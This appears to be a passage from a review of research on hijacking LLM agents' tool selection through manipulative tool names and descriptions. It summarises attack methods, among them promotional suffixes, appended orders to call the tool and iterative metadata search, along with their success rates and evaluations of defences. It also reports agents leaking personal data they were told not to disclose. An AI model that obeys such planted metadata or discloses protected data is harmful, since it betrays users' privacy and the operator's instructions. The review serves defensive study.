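The abstract reports success rates of 81% to 95% across ten simulated scenarios in fields such as finance and healthcare. Those figures are for what the paper calls targeted attacks, in which the attacker knows the agent's field and its available tools. In untargeted attacks, the attacker knows neither. The table gives the success rates for both and compares AMA with a simpler attack that asks a language model to write attractive metadata, without a search.

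| Model (year) | Informed attacker, simple request | Informed attacker, AMA | Uninformed attacker, simple request | Uninformed attacker, AMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 83.60% | 95.58% | 73.80% | 83.10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 90.40% | 94.80% | 74.00% | 76.55% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | 86.40% | 94.54% | 25.60% | 38.95% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 72.40% | 81.43% | 6.83% | 23.10% |

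Knowledge of the agent mattered much more on some models than on others. Without it, AMA lost about 12 points on Gemma 3 but 58 on GPT-4o-mini. It is realistic to assume an attacker has this knowledge when targeting specialised agents, because someone who publishes a tool for a known purpose, such as managing investment portfolios, can probably guess the agent's field, and popular tools are public. The assumption is less realistic for an attacker with no particular kind of agent in mind.

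AMA's search contributed less than the headline results suggest. For an informed attacker, the simple request alone succeeded 72% to 90% of the time, and AMA added 4 to 12 percentage points. Its largest gain was 16 points, on GPT-4o-mini with an uninformed attacker. The main results don't include a tool with plain, honest metadata, so they can't show how much of either attack's success came from attractive wording. Mo and colleagues did find that claims to be comprehensive, or to offer insight across many fields, were especially attractive to the agents.

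They also tested an older attack that appends a direct order to use the tool. Combining that order with AMA raised the success rate to at least 95% on every model, even when the attacker was uninformed. On GPT-4o-mini, the uninformed attacker's success rate rose from 23.10% to 97.20%. An attacker who knows little about the agent therefore has a strong reason to add a command, which a filter that looks for planted commands could detect.

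These rates are not directly comparable with MPMA's. The agents in these scenarios follow a planned workflow and appear able to call several tools for one task, so a call to the attacker's tool doesn't always replace a call to a legitimate one.

### Private data leaves with the call

The researchers gave the agents personal details from a public dataset called AI4Privacy and marked them in the system prompt as not to be disclosed, but the agents disclosed them anyway. On Gemma 3, agents chose an informed attacker's tool 95.58% of the time, and the leakage score, which measures how closely the leaked text matches the original details, was 94.69%. These two figures were within two percentage points of each other on every model, for both informed and uninformed attackers. Once an agent had chosen the tool, it filled in nearly everything the tool requested, though the models gave out credit card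 numbers somewhat less readily.

The tool could also collect the user's request and the agent's role description from the system prompt. Leakage scores for these ranged from about 70% to 97% with an informed attacker and from 21% to 87% with an uninformed one.

Mo and colleagues say the attack barely disrupts the user's own task, which would make it hard to notice. Under the informed attack, the three open models completed at least 97% of tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 85.86%. Under the uninformed attack, GPT-4o-mini completed only 46.30%. The results table has no baseline without an attack, so GPT-4o-mini's low figures may reflect trouble with the tasks rather than the attack.

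### Query rewriting, system-prompt warnings and MCP

The researchers tested two prompt-based defences. The first rewrites the user's request to remove anything an attacker has inserted while keeping its meaning. The second adds a warning to the system prompt, telling the agent to reject tools whose metadata or behaviour looks hostile or abnormal. In a separate test, they connected the agents to their tools through MCP. The table shows AMA's success rate in each case.

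| Model and attacker | No defence | Rewritten request | System-prompt warning | Through MCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, informed | 95.58% | 90.50% | 89.00% | 84.50% |
| Gemma 3, uninformed | 83.10% | 83.60% | 60.80% | 75.40% |
| Llama 3.3, informed | 94.80% | 96.93% | 90.40% | 85.78% |
| Llama 3.3, uninformed | 76.55% | 81.30% | 57.60% | 58.56% |
| Qwen2.5, informed | 94.54% | 94.92% | 94.46% | 88.21% |
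| Qwen2.5, uninformed | 38.95% | 36.80% | 33.40% | 27.33% |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 81.43% | 81.15% | 77.14% | 81.05% |
| GPT-4o-mini, uninformed | 23.10% | 26.57% | 11.17% | 20.33% |

Rewriting the request made little difference to AMA's success rate, which rose slightly in five of the eight rows. This is expected because AMA's text is in the tool's metadata, which the defence doesn't change. The same defence cut the success rate of the older attack, which appends an order, by about 6 to 26 points.

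The warning cut the uninformed attack's success rate by about 6 to 22 points, and roughly halved it on GPT-4o-mini, although Mo and colleagues describe both defences as nearly useless against AMA. It also lowered the agents' task completion by between one and five points. Against an informed attacker, the warning reduced the success rate by less than seven points on every model, perhaps because metadata written for the agent's own field contains less that the model would reject. When the attacker combined AMA with a direct order, the warning changed the uninformed success rate by less than one point.

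MCP isn't designed to judge descriptions, so any protection it gives is incidental. The largest drop under MCP was 18 points, on Llama 3.3 with an uninformed attacker, while GPT-4o-mini's rates fell by less than three points. These figures don't fit well with Mo and colleagues' claim that MCP helped the more cautious models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5, and did little for the other two. With the uninformed attacker, Llama 3.3 also completed only 58.56% of tasks, down from 98.75%, so some of its drop may come from agents that failed the task.

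The abstract of Mo and colleagues' NeurIPS paper also reports that AMA remains effective against auditors, which inspect tools for signs of an attack, but it gives no detection rate. A third-party summary of the paper puts the rate at about 55%, but this is weak evidence because the summary also misattributes the older attack's 6-to-26-point drop to AMA. If the figure is right, an auditor would catch more than half of the attacker's tools, and its value to a tool directory would depend on how many legitimate tools it also flagged.

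## Later defences: rewritten descriptions, statistical testing, permissions and directory rules

The filters in the ToolHijacker tests looked for suspicious text and mostly missed it. Another defence is to rewrite every tool description in neutral language, whether or not it looks manipulative. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new attack and tests this defence against it.

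### ToolTweak and neutral rewriting

The ToolTweak attacker is an ordinary publisher on a tool marketplace who can edit a tool's name and description but not its list of inputs. The attacker can read the rival tools, see a sample of users' requests and find out how often agents choose the tool. A language model uses this information to write a new name and description, and the next usage figures show whether they worked. The process repeats for ten rounds, and the attacker keeps the version with the highest selection rate.

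Sneh and colleagues tested six models on ten tasks, each with 100 requests and five suitable tools from ToolBench. They attacked every tool in turn and shuffled the list. This avoids MPMA's baseline problem, because the average selection rate across all five tools must be about 20% if the model always picks one of them. Before the attack, it was between 18.8% and 20.1%.

ToolTweak raised the average to 81.6% on DeepSeek Chat. On the other five models, a fixed suffix that required no search did better, even though ToolTweak's figures are the best of ten rounds on the requests that guided its search. The suffix was the same four promotional sentences at the end of each description, which told the agent to call the tool whenever possible and made claims about the tool's quality and popularity.

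As a defence, the researchers had the agent's own model rewrite every description as objectively as it could, removing opinions and keeping the essential information. They also let the attacker adapt by running the ToolTweak search against an agent that was already rewriting descriptions. The table shows how often the models chose the attacker's tool.

| Model (year) | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, rewritten | ToolTweak, rewritten, attacker adapts | Suffix | Suffix, rewritten |
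| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Chat (2024) | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini (2025) | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 89.4% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025) | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 20.4% |

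Rewriting the descriptions removed most of the suffix's gain. It was less effective against ToolTweak, especially on GPT-OSS-20B, and when the attacker adapted, the rates on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 returned to their undefended levels. The search is therefore worth the effort for an attacker mainly when a defender rewrites the descriptions.

Rewriting leaves the tool's name unchanged and tends to preserve any claim that sounds factual. Names had a strong effect on some of these small models. Given two otherwise identical tools whose names ended in 1 and 2, Qwen2.5 7B chose the one ending in 1 72.6% of the time, averaged over both list orders. Names seldom mattered in the 2026 experiments on newer models. Factual-sounding claims survive because the rewriting model has to keep the essential information and can't verify claims about accuracy or coverage, which ToolTweak's attacker deliberately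 writes. The paper doesn't separate the effects of names and claims.

Sneh and colleagues give no figures for the drawbacks of rewriting. It takes an extra model call for each description, although a platform could do this once and store the result. A more serious drawback would be losing details that help an agent choose well. In their study of flawed MCP descriptions, Wang and colleagues found that the functionality and accuracy of a description had the largest effects on selection, at 11.6% and 8.8%. The ToolTweak tests can't show whether rewriting damages such details, because all five tools suited the task and the researchers treated an even split between them as ideal.

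Their second defence, a perplexity filter, failed before they could measure any effect on selection. The attacker's descriptions had slightly lower perplexity on average than the originals, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them. In the abstract, they credit both defences with reducing bias, but their results support this only for rewriting. The researchers noticed that the attacker's descriptions were usually much longer, and they suggest a classifier that combines length with perplexity. They didn't build one, and it might also flag thorough descriptions from honest publishers.

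### LLMCert-T: a test in which the attacker reacts

A defence can look good against a fixed attack and then fail once the attacker adapts. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, introduced a testing method called LLMCert-T that builds this reaction into every trial. In the main experiments, which they revised in 2026, a trial runs as follows:

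1. The tester draws a user request and a library of 300 ordinary tools.
2. A language model writes five new tools and adds them to the library. They consist of metadata only, with no working code behind them.
3. The retriever shortlists ten tools and the selector picks one.
4. A judge, which combines fixed rules with another language model, decides whether the choice is acceptable. If it isn't, the trial ends in failure.
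5. If it is, the first model sees what the selector chose and replaces the five added tools with more tempting ones. The agent passes the trial if it chooses acceptably for ten rounds.

The distraction test adds tools that can't do the job but look more authoritative than the genuine ones, with labels suggesting a newer version or an official endorsement. The saturation test adds near-copies meant to crowd suitable tools off the shortlist, much as ToolFlood does.

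After n trials with s passes, the method calculates an upper bound on the agent's true pass rate. The bound is the value of p that solves:

P(s or fewer passes in n trials, if the true pass rate is p) = 0.05

In the distraction test, an agent using Llama 3.1 8B passed about 180 of 1,000 trials. If its true pass rate were 20%, it would be expected to pass 200, and the chance of seeing 180 or fewer would be about 6%. At 20.1% the chance drops to about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true pass rate is no higher than about 20%. An upper bound like this can show that an agent is unreliable if it is low, but it cannot show that an agent is safe.

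One bad choice in ten rounds fails the whole trial, so the 0.20 bound also doesn't mean that four in five choices were bad. With a single round, the bound was 0.50. Yeon and colleagues compare the ten-round bounds with the agents' accuracy without added tools, which was 71% to 77%, but that accuracy is for single choices. If an agent with 77% accuracy made independent errors, it would pass only about 7% of ten-round trials even without an attacker. Errors on a repeated request are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would be higher, but the paper doesn't report it. The single-round results give a fairer comparison. Llama 3.1 8B chose acceptably 77% of the time without the added tools and 48% with them, which is still a large drop.

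Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers made sure that the shortlist always included a suitable tool, the ten-round bound in the distraction test rose to 0.43, but the selector still often chose a tool that didn't work.

### Five defences under the same test

Yeon and colleagues then added five defences, one at a time. The first was a retriever that merges near-identical tools and undoes swaps between similar-looking letters. The second was a monitor that flags suspicious phrases, such as warnings and brand endorsements. The other three were a perplexity filter and the two training methods that had failed against ToolHijacker, StruQ and SecAlign. The table shows the upper bound on the pass rate for each defence, first with added tools written without regard to the defence and then with tools written to get around it. A higher bound is better.

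| Defence | Distraction | Saturation | Distraction, attacker adapts | Saturation, attacker adapts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Improved retriever | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Phrase monitor | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| StruQ | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SecAlign | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Results varied by about 0.02 between random seeds, so several of the improvements in the distraction test are hard to distinguish from noise. The better retriever and the perplexity filter helped a lot against near-copies, but most of that gain disappeared when the attacker adapted. The phrase monitor did better in a separate test with tools that requested administrator rights, raising the bound from 0.65 to 0.82. Those tools had to mention the rights they requested, so the monitor had phrases to detect.

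Letting the agent retry twice, with feedback on what had gone wrong, also helped, raising the bound from 0.50 to 0.70 in the single-round distraction test. Retries would do little against AMA, which takes the user's data on the first call, or against MPMA, where the attacker's tool works and so the agent sees no failure.

The four main selectors were open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the defence results are for Llama 3.1 8B (2024) alone. Larger models may do better. The researchers also tested tools written against one model on another, without changing them. Tools written against the small models gave bounds of 0.32 to 0.39 on the other small models and 0.40 to 0.55 on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025).

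In November 2026, Dai, Sun and colleagues found in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that text filters still miss manipulated metadata.

### Limiting what a tool can do

If an agent can't reliably avoid the attacker's tool, the system around it can at least limit the damage. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, June 2026) proposes that a server work out what each request needs and temporarily withhold everything else. The server reads only the user's message, so text in a document or tool description can't directly widen the permissions. It records which kinds of action the request justifies, on which data and within what limits. Then it hides the tools that don't fit and checks each proposed call against the record. For a request to summarise this month's records, the agent would see tools that read records but not the bulk export tool, even if the user's account allows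 exports.

This helps when the attacker's tool does something different from what the user asked for, but it can't choose between two weather tools. Zhu and Wang concede that their system may miss a deceptive tool that is authorised and fits the request, and the attacker's tool meets both conditions in most selection hijacking. They recommend adding signed metadata, checking where a tool came from, and monitoring what it does.

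The researchers tested the system with three open models on invented tasks, some modelled on attacks such as ToolHijacker and ToolTweak. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 unsafe actions as drafts for a person to review and carried out none. This result is less impressive because the system also completed none of the 108 harmless tasks without review. It turned 36 of them into drafts, and most of the rest failed because the model had written an invalid call. The researchers also didn't run the same models without the new layer, so it's unclear how much protection the layer added.

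A narrower fix would tie each request to a provider. According to *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026), MCP applications have no mandatory check that the tool an agent selects belongs to the provider the user intended. Such a check would stop an impostor from taking a request meant for a particular company's tool, but it wouldn't help someone who asks about the weather with no provider in mind.

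### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

Directories can reject manipulative metadata before an agent reads it. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which cover the directory shared by ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, have a "fair play" rule that bans text that manipulates "how the model selects or uses other plugins or their tools". The guidelines also tell publishers to avoid words like "best" and "official" in tool names, and they ban comparisons with other products and unverifiable claims.

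Anthropic's *Software Directory Policy* places more emphasis on accuracy, requiring descriptions to "precisely match actual functionality" and say narrowly when an agent should use the tool. It also prohibits software from interfering with Claude's use of other tools. A description that promotes products or services fails Anthropic's review criteria for MCP connectors.

Applied to the published attacks, the rules would probably work out as follows.

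| Wording | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An order to prefer the tool (ToolHijacker's second part) | Explicit ban | Ban on interference with other tools |
| A claim to be the best (MPMA's direct version) | Ban on promotional names and unverifiable claims | Ban on promotion |
| Popularity and endorsement claims (ToolTweak's suffix) | Ban unless verifiable | Ban if false or promotional |
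| Exaggerated breadth (AMA) | Ban on overly broad use | Requirement for narrow, accurate descriptions |
| An accurate description full of likely search words | Allowed | Allowed |

The rules also cover some of what attackers hope to gain. Both companies limit the data a tool may collect, which would rule out AMA's requests for private details. Both also ban advertising, and OpenAI doesn't let plugins sell subscriptions or other digital services, so MPMA's publisher would have trouble making money there.

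Enforcing the rules is harder. MPMA's toned-down advertisements and ToolTweak's factual-sounding claims could pass a reviewer who has no way to check them. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and lists it by default under a "Community" label. Only some listings get a "Verified" review, in which reviewers test every tool. Testing could expose a tool that doesn't work, but a boastful description of a working tool might still get through. The two companies' published rules include no figures on how many tools they have rejected or removed for manipulation.

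The rules apply only within each company's own directory. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected more than 1.3 million tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, and users can install many such tools without going through OpenAI or Anthropic.

A publisher may also change a description after it has passed review. OpenAI can remove a plugin it has approved, and Anthropic conducts ongoing reviews, but agents may read the new text before anyone notices. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that applications store a fingerprint of each tool's description when the tool is first registered and warn the user if the description changes. This would catch a switch from honest to manipulative text, but not a description that was manipulative from the start.

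### Newer models and real cases

No one seems to have published a rerun of ToolHijacker, MPMA, AMA or ToolTweak on models released in 2026. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) measures how a description's framing biases an agent's choice, and *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025) includes GPT-5.3 in a test of whether manipulated descriptions that work on one model also work on another. Neither repeats the original attacks, so nobody knows how much the success rates of those attacks have changed.

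There also seems to be no public, documented case of a publisher winning calls by manipulating a tool's metadata. The closest evidence comes from *Ads for Agents* (2026), which confirmed 101,363 live MCP endpoints, studied the advertisements they served and traced 173 advertising networks. These advertisements appear in tool results, which the agent reads only after choosing a tool, but they show that some publishers already make money from what agents read, which is the motive MPMA assumes.

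*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 400 servers from a registry of 24,135 and found no near-identical tool descriptions by different authors. This suggests mass copying isn't common, but fewer than half of the servers started properly, and a sample this small would rarely include both a copy and its original.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think Twice Before You Act* that honest publishers also optimise their descriptions, so real cases would be difficult to find even with better data.
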